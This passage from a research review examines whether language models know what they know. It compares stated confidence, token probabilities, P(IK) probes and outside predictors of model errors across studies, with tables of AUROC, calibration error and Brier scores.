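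*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) examined one such model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, more closely. Across 1,000 trivia questions, the model answered 57.2% correctly but gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7%. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than guessing. The spread of its probabilities for the first token of the answer had an AUROC of 0.701, so the model's output contained information about correctness that its stated percentages left out.

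Cacioli then tried to train the model to state that information. For each of 2,000 other questions, Cacioli drew ten answers and turned the number of correct ones into a confidence target between 5% and 95%. The plan, registered in advance, was to train only on questions where the most common answer was right. That left almost only high targets, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. When Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions, it rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. In practice, the trained model stated only 95%, when it was right 77.1% of the time, or 5%, when it was right 22.3% of the time. It therefore discriminated fairly well but was still off by 17 or 18 points at both ends. Its accuracy also fell, to 49.7%. Cacioli treats the second attempt as exploratory because it wasn't part of the registered plan.

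Prompts can affect stated confidence as much as training does. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence on the harder tests was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. On easier tests, such as sorting news stories by topic, stated confidence was often at least as well calibrated as those probabilities. When the prompt was reworded, Mistral-7B-Instruct almost never gave a usable number on three of the five tests.

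### Probabilities for facts

Researchers can measure a model's confidence without asking the model to state it, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to whole sentences. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) did this for 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, using 7,731 facts, such as where the Baloch politician Balach Marri died. For each fact, they wrote one sentence per candidate answer ("Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", "Balach Marri died in Iran"), had the model assign a probability to each sentence, and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. They took the highest as the model's confidence.

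Most of the models were overconfident. Kissling and colleagues measured the gap between confidence and accuracy with a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin. They then worded every statement in five ways and averaged the model's confidence over the five, counting a wording as zero if it led the model to a different answer. Averaging reduced the error from 0.114 to 0.034 for Qwen3.5-9B, and also lowered it for most of the other models.

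The two figures aren't quite comparable, though. When the wordings led to different answers, Kissling and colleagues scored the answer with the lowest confidence. That answer may have come up under only one of the five wordings, in which case its averaged confidence can't exceed 20% and it is probably wrong. Some of the improvement may therefore come from scoring easier cases. The sensitivity to wording is still a real finding, because a model that changes its answer when someone rephrases the question doesn't know the fact reliably.

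Calibration error was also lower in the more accurate models, which Kissling and colleagues find worrying. A model that is always 90% confident has a calibration error of 50 points if it gets 40% of questions right and only 10 points if it gets 80% right, though its confidence is no more informative. Newer models may be better calibrated partly because they are more accurate.

### Released models since 2025

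*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered questions on science, reading, logic and other subjects and stated a probability for each answer. On average, they were 88% confident and 79% accurate.

That nine-point gap depends on the mix of questions. The models were overconfident on hard logic problems from law-school admission tests, and all but the smallest were underconfident on the easier science and reading questions. Psychologists have found the same "hard-easy effect" in people. One explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal that varies less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it stays too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Michael and colleagues also discarded 54 responses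 containing phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", some of the plainest expressions of doubt in the experiment, because their plan had no rule for scoring them.

A further test, LifeEval, is designed to vary only the difficulty of the question. The model is told a person's sex and an age they reached, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. On average, the models were 34.2% confident of being within one year, when the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% confident of being within 20 years, when it was 92.0%. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, against 0.150 for the other six. Their guesses were only slightly more accurate (54.2% against 52.8%), so their lower ECE came almost entirely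 from the confidence they stated.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports accuracy, ECE and Brier scores for a range of more recent models, which vary widely. The last column below is not from the benchmark. It gives the Brier score of a forecaster that always states the model's average accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecaster's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
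| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

If the accuracy and Brier figures cover the same answers, the top four models' confidence carried information about which answers were right. To test this, each model can be compared with a constant forecaster that gives every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini's score came largely from answering more questions correctly, while Claude's confidence improved more on the constant forecaster. The bottom three models did no better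 than the constant forecaster. Their confidence may still have been somewhat higher on correct answers than on wrong ones, but poor calibration cancelled out the benefit. A human tester had a lower ECE than any of the models.

Good calibration doesn't require high accuracy. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had an average calibration error of 0.13 on a task of filling gaps in proofs, although it got only 41% right. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had errors of 0.12, and at GPT-5.2's highest confidence level, its confidence was within one percentage point of its accuracy. For some other models, the difference was usually 70 to 90 points.

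Newer models aren't always better calibrated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. It gave almost every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels and was close to calibrated under normal conditions, but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. In the buried-evidence condition, models from six companies gave 167 wrong answers in total, 120 of them with a stated confidence above 80%.

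The largest gap between confidence and correctness in a recent frontier model comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and then give a probability for each. The probabilities averaged 61.7%, but the model resolved 10.3% of the conjectures. Its ECE was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, compared with about 0.09 for always forecasting 10.3%.

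Letting the model choose the problems made this a severe test. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would stay calibrated on the problems it chose, because its 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time whichever questions it picks. But a forecaster that errs in both directions will pick the problems where it overrates its chances and leave out those where it underrates them. The result shows that the model judged poorly which problems to attempt, and making that judgement is one of the main things self-knowledge would be good for. Because the model chose the problems, the result doesn't show that it would be 51 points overconfident about a random set of conjectures.

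### Where the information could come from

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts calibration directly as self-awareness. Its "meta-evaluation" score, listed under metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), is 1 minus the ECE on two sets of very hard exam questions. A model that gave its average accuracy as its confidence on every question would get full marks. Another score, "knowledge boundary", is the share of questions on which the model's claim to know or not know the answer matches whether it got the question right. A model that got 20% of the questions right and always claimed not to know the answer would score 80%.

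Better measures show that the confidence of at least some models carries information about whether they are right. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones in the largest 2022 model, and Claude Opus 4.6's Brier score is far lower than a model could get by giving every answer the same confidence.

However, none of these scores shows where the information comes from, since something like the topic table could match them. On LifeEval, for example, a model could use a life table to work out the chance that a guess will fall within 20 years, and it would be perfectly calibrated without any information about its own abilities.

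The same doubt applies to Cacioli's trained model, even though the shuffled control ruled out that it had only learned a format. Its training data recorded how often Gemma answered each of 2,000 trivia questions correctly, and obscure questions would have had low counts. The model could have learned to recognise obscure questions, to detect whether it had stored the answer, or some of both. Seo and colleagues propose a way to estimate how much of such a score comes from the question alone. Another check would be to train a different model on Gemma's record and see how close it comes to 0.774.

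## Does confidence carry over to unfamiliar domains?

Testing a model's confidence on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on helps show whether it detects when it lacks an answer or only recognises hard questions. An obscure name suggests that a trivia question is hard but doesn't help in judging a long division problem, so a rule based on such cues should fail when the questions change. A signal that depends on the model's own state should carry over better, because a model can lack an answer in any subject.

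*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives extreme examples of both success and failure in carrying over to a new domain, though for a simpler ability, telling true statements from false ones. It compares a classifier that sees only a statement's wording with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). Both learned from statements that one number is larger than another, then judged statements that one number is smaller than another. The wording classifier got every statement wrong, as it would if it had learned to call a statement true whenever the larger number came first. A probe on a model with 13 billion parameters got 7% right, so it had apparently learned a similar rule. After training on both kinds of comparison, the probe got 97% right on statements about Spanish–English translation, while the wording classifier got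 49%, no better than guessing.

Transfer is still imperfect evidence that a model knows what it knows. Confidence can carry over because some surface cues work across domains. Obscure names, for example, signal hard questions in both geography and sport. Failure to transfer doesn't prove that a model lacks self-knowledge either, because a network might represent having stored a fact differently from being able to do a sum. A change of questions (a distribution shift) can also change how often the model is right, which makes its confidence miscalibrated even if it still tends to be higher for correct answers.

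### Stated confidence in arithmetic

Lin and colleagues built 21 arithmetic tasks and divided them into subtypes by number of digits and number format. They trained GPT-3 on addition, subtraction and similar tasks such as rounding, using its accuracy on 100 questions of each subtype as the confidence target. Then they tested it, with no further training, on multiplication and division, and on a "multi-answer" set of questions with many right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". GPT-3's median accuracy across question types was 21% in training and 65% on the multi-answer set, so to stay calibrated it had to become much more confident on these unfamiliar questions.

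Lin and colleagues scored GPT-3's stated percentages by squared error (the Brier score, here multiplied by 100), so lower is better. Their baseline was a constant guess, set to the value that scored best on the training questions. On the multi-answer questions, GPT-3 scored 22.0 and the baseline 34.1. On multiplication and division, GPT-3 scored 15.5 and the baseline 15.3, so its confidence was no better than giving the same percentage for every question.

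The win on the multi-answer questions is smaller than it looks. If the model's accuracy on the new questions is a and the constant guess is c, the constant's Brier score is

a(1 − a) + (c − a)².

GPT-3 was 31.1 percentage points more accurate on the multi-answer questions than in training, so the second term is 0.311², or 9.7 on this scale. Without that term, the constant would have scored 24.4. A forecaster who knew only GPT-3's average accuracy on the new questions would have scored within 2.4 points of GPT-3. But GPT-3 did not have that average, and its confidence was still too low overall, so it must have separated easier questions from harder ones reasonably well.

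| Source of confidence | Multi-answer | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, stated as a percentage | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-3, stated as one of five words | 29.0 | 12.7 |
| Hand-made heuristics | 29.7 | 17.7 |
| Linear probe | 31.2 | 14.0 |
| Probability of the answer, no training | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| Constant from the training questions | 34.1 | 15.3 |
| Constant with the right average (calculated) | 24.4 | 14.6 |

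The heuristics in the table are the simple statistical model based on surface features such as the number of digits. This model scored worse than GPT-3, so Lin and colleagues concluded that such rules could not fully explain GPT-3's confidence. The comparison used a version of GPT-3 that stated its confidence as one of five words, while the main results use percentages, so the paper gives two scores for stated confidence on the same questions. The words were arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam", which worked slightly better than "low" and "high". On the multi-answer questions, the heuristics scored only 0.7 points worse than the word version, and both did worse than a constant with the right average. The evidence against heuristics is stronger on multiplication and division, where the gap was 5 points.

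The linear probe is a classifier that takes as input GPT-3's embedding of a question and its answer, which is a list of numbers summarising the text. The embeddings came from a GPT-3 model tuned to recognise similar texts, so they contained nothing from the confidence training. On multiplication and division the probe scored 14.0, better than the heuristics. Lin and colleagues took this as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already had relevant features and only had to learn to express them. They also found that GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated after seeing 50 examples in its prompt as after fine-tuning, and 50 examples seem too few to teach it anything new about so many types of question. Neither result shows whether those features reflect GPT-3's own state or the difficulty of the question.

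The training labels were averages for whole subtypes, so they could not have taught GPT-3 to tell right answers from wrong ones within a subtype. Lin and colleagues found that as training went on, GPT-3 matched these averages more closely, but its Brier score on individual answers levelled off or got worse. They stopped training after about 2,700 of the 10,000 examples. Where the score got worse, the labels were probably overwriting information that GPT-3 already had about particular answers.

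When Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on multiplication and division instead, its stated percentages scored 36.3 on the multi-answer questions (lower is better). That was slightly better than the constant's 40.1 but far worse than the 24.5 of a constant with the right average. GPT-3 got most multiplications and divisions wrong, so its training data contained hardly any confidence levels above 50%. Lin and colleagues suspect that it only states percentages that appeared in training.

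### From trivia to other tasks

The labels for P(IK) were better suited to this test because they recorded the model's accuracy on each question. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network along with the extra output that predicts P(IK), at first on trivia questions only. They then tested their largest model on arithmetic, LAMBADA (predicting the missing last word of a passage), writing Python functions, and GSM8K (school math word problems). For comparison, they trained another classifier on all of these tasks except GSM8K.

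| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained broadly | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained broadly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

When trained only on trivia, P(IK) ranked questions better than chance on every task, and larger models transferred better than smaller ones. Its probabilities on the new tasks were often poorly calibrated, mostly because they were too low. On arithmetic, it separated the sums the model could do from those it couldn't almost as well as the broadly trained classifier did, but its Brier score was more than four times as high, so most of the error was in the scale of its probabilities. On LAMBADA, it gave nearly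 every passage a low probability, and its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always giving 50%.

The high AUROC on arithmetic is less informative than it seems, because longer sums are harder for almost any model, and a classifier could rank them well by giving longer numbers lower scores. The large gains from broad training also suggest that the trivia classifier relied partly on cues specific to trivia. If it had found a general signal of knowing the answer, examples from other tasks should not have raised its AUROC on LAMBADA from 0.606 to 0.853. But the classifier also improved on GSM8K, which neither training set included. More varied training makes cues that work on only one task less useful, so the classifier has to rely on whatever the tasks share, which could be a signal of the model's own knowledge or a better sense of general difficulty. Kadavath and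 colleagues tried to separate these by comparing two models, and that experiment is discussed with the evidence on outside predictors.

The labels can also count lucky guesses as knowledge, as Owain Evans pointed out to Kadavath and colleagues. If a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks one at random, it will be right about three times in four, so the label will be about 75% even if the model doesn't know which numbers are composite. Many of Lin and colleagues' multi-answer questions are of this kind.

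*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later reported a similar result. A P(IK) classifier for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on science questions from a single benchmark, ARC, and tested on five others, including GSM8K. The paper found "a degree of generalization" across tasks and difficulty levels.

### Articles and hints

Kadavath and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a relevant article to the prompt. Their 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% to the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When they put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although P(IK) training had used only questions without articles. Across many trivia questions, adding a relevant article raised the average P(IK), and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier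 to find in them.

P(IK) rose once the model could answer the question, so it is not just a fixed rating of the question's topic. But the information that made the difference was in the prompt. Someone who had never used the model would also raise their estimate of its chance of answering correctly after reading the founding date and the name of the state in the article. P(IK) could even have risen because the prompt contained a long passage that shared several words with the question. A test with an article on the same subject that left out the answer would have helped to check this.

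Kadavath and colleagues came closer to such a test by adding worked solutions to GSM8K problems as hints. P(IK) tended to rise as they showed more of the solution. They also tried bad hints, taken from the model's own attempts that had ended in a wrong answer, and irrelevant hints, taken from other problems. Bad hints still raised P(IK), but less than good ones did, and irrelevant hints lowered it. So P(IK) depends at least roughly on whether the added text helps, not just on its presence.

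Telling good hints from bad ones is a useful ability for a system that has to decide whether to look something up. But it is closer to judging a solution than to self-knowledge, because a good mathematics student could sort the same hints without knowing anything about the model. P(IK) would be better evidence of self-knowledge if it rose most on the problems where the hint helped this model, and less where the model failed despite a good hint.

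Kadavath and colleagues concluded instead that models may store knowledge in long-term memory in much the same way as they use information in the prompt. If this conjecture is right, the rise from 18% to 78% would be indirect evidence that P(IK) also responds to stored facts.

### Training on graded answers

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues trained confidence on a much more varied set of questions. They had models from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families answer about 20,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, then graded the answers. They then trained the models to predict, from a question and a proposed answer, whether the answer was right. They compared a probe, which left the network unchanged, with fine-tuning that also adjusted the network. Training on a thousand graded answers was almost as useful as training on all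 20,000.

The fine-tuned models' confidence carried over well to new subjects and formats. Their training data contained almost no social science, but their confidence was about as good on social science questions as on other subjects in the exam benchmark MMLU. A probe trained on multiple-choice questions did not work well on the same questions without the options. Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions did, and even outperformed a probe trained on the open-ended format. The fine-tuned models also gave lower confidence on the unanswerable questions in the SelfAware test, but Seo and colleagues argue that a model can recognise those from the question alone.

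Kapoor and colleagues then asked whether the models had learned something like the topic table, which the researchers compared to a spreadsheet of how often a friend makes mistakes in each language she speaks. Anyone who can recognise the language can use the spreadsheet without understanding what she says. The other possibility was more like learning the languages and listening for the mistakes.

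One experiment kept the record of which questions a model had got right but replaced all its answers with wrong ones. A model trained on this data could learn which kinds of question tend to go wrong, but not what a wrong answer looks like. It still did about as well as the probe, though significantly worse than a model trained on the real answers. So a good part of the confidence came from knowing which kinds of question tend to go wrong, and the rest from some ability to judge the answers.

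Judging an answer doesn't require self-knowledge. A fine-tuned Mistral 7B was better at sorting LLaMA-2 7B's right and wrong answers than a fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B was, and a classifier using general-purpose sentence embeddings matched the probe. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the confidence was probably not specific to the model. This evidence suggests that confidence can transfer well across subjects and formats without privileged access, because knowing a subject helps a model judge anybody's answers.

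### Probes that see only the question

Because a model that has only read the question has no answer to judge, its internal state at that point is a better place to look for self-knowledge. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues recorded the activations of six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, at the last token of each question. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and subtracted one average from the other:

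w = μ(right) − μ(wrong).

The result, w, is a direction in the space of possible activations. To score a new question with activations h, they measured how far h lies along that direction from the midpoint m between the two averages:

score = (h − m) · w / |w|.

They learned the direction from trivia questions, then tested it on questions about the birth years of notable people, the countries where cities are located and Olympic gold medallists, as well as simple sums and GSM8K problems. For comparison, they trained an outside predictor on the same trivia, giving it only an OpenAI model's embedding of each question's text. They also asked each model to state its confidence. The table shows the AUROC for each method, averaged here over the six models.

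| Test questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, where both had trained, the outside predictor was slightly better than the probe for five of the six models. On the next four sets, the probe was better in 23 of 24 comparisons. We would expect this pattern if the predictor had learned cues and the probe had found something more general. The probe's direction also seems to reflect something like confidence. Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer, and those questions were at the low end of the direction, below the questions the models attempted and got wrong.

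However, the direction might reflect how famous the subject of the question is. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, the highest scores went to Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, whom every model knows about. Fame is a cue that carries over easily between questions about people, cities and Olympic teams. A language model's activations may record it better than a text embedding does, so a second language model's activations would make a fairer outside predictor. Cencerrado and colleagues also found that directions learned from the smaller question sets were mostly unrelated to each other, and that some seemed to capture cues specific to one set.

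None of the methods worked on GSM8K, where the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.60. Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that a network may represent correctness differently in factual recall and in mathematical reasoning. A simpler possibility is that whether a model remembers a birth year is largely settled when it reads the question, but whether it solves a word problem depends on steps it hasn't taken yet.

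### Recall and reasoning

Probes and other confidence methods usually carry over between question sets that pose the same kind of task. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports that a probe calibrated on trivia lost little on other factual questions. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), probes held up reasonably well on new data from the same domain but not consistently across domains. *BaseCal* (2026) describes a method that trains on a model's own internal signals and needs no graded answers. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was on average practically the same on question sets it had not trained on, including trivia and MMLU.

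Confidence is harder to carry over from one kind of task to another. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on Llama 2's internal states to predict whether it would hallucinate. After training on question answering, the classifier was 73% accurate on unseen question-answering tasks and 65% accurate on translation. After training on translation, it was 74% accurate on unseen translation tasks but only 37.5% accurate on question answering, which is worse than random guessing. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that information about confidence in a network's activations carried over between datasets that needed similar reasoning, but found no stable pattern of transfer between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

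The geometry of the activations may explain why a probe can fail to transfer between tasks. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that the directions separating right answers from wrong ones are nearly perpendicular for different tasks, so position along one gives little information about position along another. The network may have several signals of correctness, or each probe may have picked up cues specific to its own task. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which studies the truth of statements rather than the correctness of answers, reports some directions that worked in every domain tested and others that worked in only one. Training a probe on a single dataset doesn't naturally isolate either kind. A failed transfer may therefore mean that the training questions were too narrow, as the better GSM8K results after broad P(IK) training also suggest.

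With some newer training methods, confidence learned on mathematics carries over to factual questions. In *CALIBER* (2026), models learned from mathematics problems to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. On trivia and GPQA's very hard science questions, their ECE was lower than that of the best methods that trained only one confidence estimate, but calibration was still imperfect. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a companion trained separately from the model to estimate its confidence stayed well calibrated on factual questions after learning from mathematics, and its discrimination remained competitive. The companion also worked on differently trained versions of the model, though less reliably when that training had changed the model's internal representations more. It is therefore unclear whether the companion had learned about one model in particular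 or about what right answers look like.

Even when a model's confidence still ranks its answers well in a new domain, its calibration may not carry over. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) describes a method that only maps a model's probabilities to new values. A mapping fitted on GSM8K also improved calibration on GSMHard, a harder version of the test, but one fitted on GSMHard generally made calibration on GSM8K worse. Michael and colleagues' hard-easy effect may explain this. If models are overconfident on both sets but much more so on GSMHard, a mapping fitted on GSM8K would help on GSMHard, while one fitted on GSMHard would push confidence on GSM8K too low.

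### Translated questions and local facts

Translating a question changes its wording but not what a model must know to answer it. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on trivia, mathematics and logic puzzles in English, and on the same questions in Marathi, a language of western India. Three native speakers also wrote 201 new questions from Marathi news reports, such as one about where in the city of Nashik a tribunal had halted tree-felling. Both models gave their confidence as a percentage before attempting each question and again after answering it.

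Translation made little difference to calibration. GPT-5.4's ECE for confidence before answering trivia was 0.195 in English and 0.205 in Marathi, while Claude's rose from 0.071 to 0.122. ECE was much higher on the local questions, at 0.421 for GPT-5.4 and 0.378 for Claude. Calibration was better for confidence after answering but still poor, with an ECE of 0.287 for GPT-5.4 and 0.255 for Claude.

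If a model could tell whether it had stored a fact, its confidence should have fallen about as much as its accuracy did on questions about little-known local events. The results suggest that it didn't, though Kale warns that the local questions differed from the translated ones in several other ways. For example, the speakers wrote them by hand, and native speakers graded the answers with partial credit.

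The AUROC results are less dramatic than the ECE results. GPT-5.4's confidence before answering the local questions had an AUROC of 0.521, which Kale describes as close to random. But its AUROC on English trivia was only 0.567, with a margin of error of 0.053, so its confidence was already poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Claude's AUROC fell further, from 0.656 on trivia to 0.558 on the local questions.

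Kale's English results also bear on why the probes failed on GSM8K. On mathematics questions, Claude's confidence had an AUROC of 0.500 before it started work, the same as guessing, and 0.791 after it had answered. GPT-5.4 improved much less, from 0.719 to 0.751, and Claude got worse on logic puzzles, from 0.767 to 0.695. At least for Claude on mathematics, confidence became informative only once there was a solution, and anyone who could follow the mathematics could have read that solution too.

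## Can an outsider predict a model's errors equally well?

The most direct test of privileged access is to have another system predict a model's errors from the same questions. Researchers usually train this outsider on a record of which questions the model got right and wrong, because the questions alone don't show how capable the model is. If the outsider predicts the errors as well as the model does, the model's confidence need not come from self-knowledge, even if it is well calibrated. If the model predicts them better, it has information that this outsider lacks, although a better outsider might have it too.

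### Questions that only one model gets right

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2022 on two 12-billion-parameter base models, A and B, with the same architecture. They trained A on four copies of a high-quality dataset, and B on one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They trained each model to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question, from its own results on trivia. In the test set, only A answered 650 of the questions correctly, and only B answered another 826 correctly.

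A and B each gave higher P(IK) ratings to the questions that they could answer and the other couldn't. If P(IK) only measured how hard a question is for any language model, both should have rated the same group of questions higher.

| Questions answered correctly by | Mean rating from A | Mean rating from B |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| B alone | 0.408 | 0.477 |

The gaps are only about 6 percentage points, but they show that P(IK) depends partly on something specific to each model. That could still be something like the topic table. For example, B was trained on more web text, so it may have known more about celebrities. Training on B's record could then have taught it to give celebrity questions a higher P(IK). Anyone with that record could have learned to do the same, so this wouldn't require B to detect whether it had stored a particular fact.

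Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained each model to predict the other's results as well as its own. If a model has privileged access, it should predict its own results better than the other model does after the same training. The table shows the AUROC of each version.

| | Predicting A's results | Predicting B's results |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| Starting from B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

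A was no better than B at predicting A's results, but B was better than A at predicting B's results, by 0.026. If B were just the better predictor, perhaps because it was trained on more varied text, it should also have beaten A on A's results, unless A had an advantage there that cancelled this out. Averaging the two models' advantages on their own results removes any general difference in predictive ability and leaves about 0.013. That is a small advantage from a single pair of models, and Kadavath and colleagues called the results mixed but encouraging. They found similar results for the questions on which the models differed.

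Even on B's results, the outsider, A's version, scored 0.346 above guessing, which is 93% of the 0.372 margin for B's own version.

### How far the question alone goes

A was a strong outsider because it had learned many of the same facts as B. Seo and colleagues used a much weaker one to estimate how much a predictor can learn from the question alone. They recorded Llama 3 8B's internal state at the point where its answer begins, and trained a small network to predict from it whether the answer would be right. They then trained a second network of the same design on the output of Sentence-BERT, a model with only 22.7 million parameters that summarises text as an embedding. Sentence-BERT can represent a question's topic and format, but it is too small to store many of the answers and has no access to Llama.

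Seo and colleagues call the second network's score the Approximate Question-side Effect. They subtract it from the first network's score to estimate the model's own contribution:

model-side contribution ≈ AUROC from Llama's internal state − AUROC from the question's summary.

On ParaRel, a collection of short factual questions, predicting Llama's errors from its internal state gave an AUROC of 0.888, and predicting them from the question's summary gave 0.826. The difference of 0.062 is what remains for any information in the state about Llama itself. On five other datasets, the summary alone scored between 0.67 and 0.70. Earlier studies had reported scores above 0.80 on such datasets as evidence that models can predict their own hallucinations.

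The summary scores this well because of shortcuts in the datasets. Llama got most questions right on some ParaRel topics and most wrong on others, so recognising the topic was enough to make good predictions. Some datasets also mix open questions with two-option questions, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. Others have incomplete answer keys, so a predictor can learn which types of question tend to have correct answers marked wrong. For example, the key for a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field might accept only "physics".

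When Seo and colleagues removed these shortcuts, both scores fell, but the score for the question's summary fell further. Keeping ParaRel's test topics out of training lowered the summary's AUROC to 0.576 and the internal state's to 0.703, which doubled the difference between them to 0.128. Removing two-option questions from HotpotQA, another trivia dataset, left scores of 0.554 for the summary and 0.732 for the internal state. However, on a set of questions that call for long answers, testing on new topics reduced the difference from 0.153 to 0.067.

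The subtraction can underestimate self-knowledge. A model that knew exactly which answers it had stored would score 1 on ParaRel but only 0.174 after the subtraction, because a question's topic also predicts much of whether the answer is stored. The subtraction can also overestimate self-knowledge. Llama's internal state probably represents the fame of a question's subject better than Sentence-BERT does, and the formula counts that difference as knowledge specific to Llama, although any other large model might have it.

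Seo and colleagues also told Llama to answer in one word, and used the highest probabilities it gave to the possible first tokens of the answer as its confidence. On new ParaRel topics, this measure had an AUROC of 0.731, better than the classifier that read Llama's full internal state. A few probabilities can hardly encode a question's topic, so this is some evidence of model-side information. But the result could still reflect general difficulty, since hard questions could make every model less certain of its first word.

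### Learning from other models' records

Training a large model as the predictor gives a more demanding comparison. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B each to predict which MMLU exam questions it and the other model would get right. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the material, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU right and Llama gets 78.3%. Kapoor and colleagues similarly found that a fine-tuned Mistral model judged Llama's answers better than Llama did.

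Hiding the answers makes the predictor's own knowledge of the subject less useful, and the two models were then about equally good at predicting each other. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen, trained to predict Llama's success, reached 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues concluded that models have little privileged information about whether they will be right.

The tie is weaker evidence than it looks. Llama gets 78.3% of the questions right, so a predictor that always predicts a correct answer would be about 78% accurate. Accuracy on this task therefore hardly distinguishes a trained predictor from a constant one, and a modest advantage from self-knowledge may not have shown up. AUROC would be a better measure.

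Xiao and colleagues then trained one predictor, based on Qwen3 8B, on the records of eight models. Its input was the model's name, the question and the full response. They compared it with predictors based on the same network but each trained on a single model's record. The pooled predictor had a higher AUROC for every model, by 0.041 on average. The table also includes two models whose records the pooled predictor was not trained on.

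| Model predicted | AUROC, trained on that model's record | AUROC, trained on eight models' records |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini (not in the eight) | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3 32B (not in the eight) | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The Qwen3 8B row is the most relevant to self-knowledge. In the first column, the network predicts its own results after training only on its own record, and it did worse than the version also trained on the records of seven other models. But Xiao and colleagues gave the pooled predictor as much training data as the eight separate predictors combined, so it saw about eight times as many examples as each of them. The comparison shows that, at least for this network, training on more data from several models worked better than training on less data from one. The network may still have information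 about itself.

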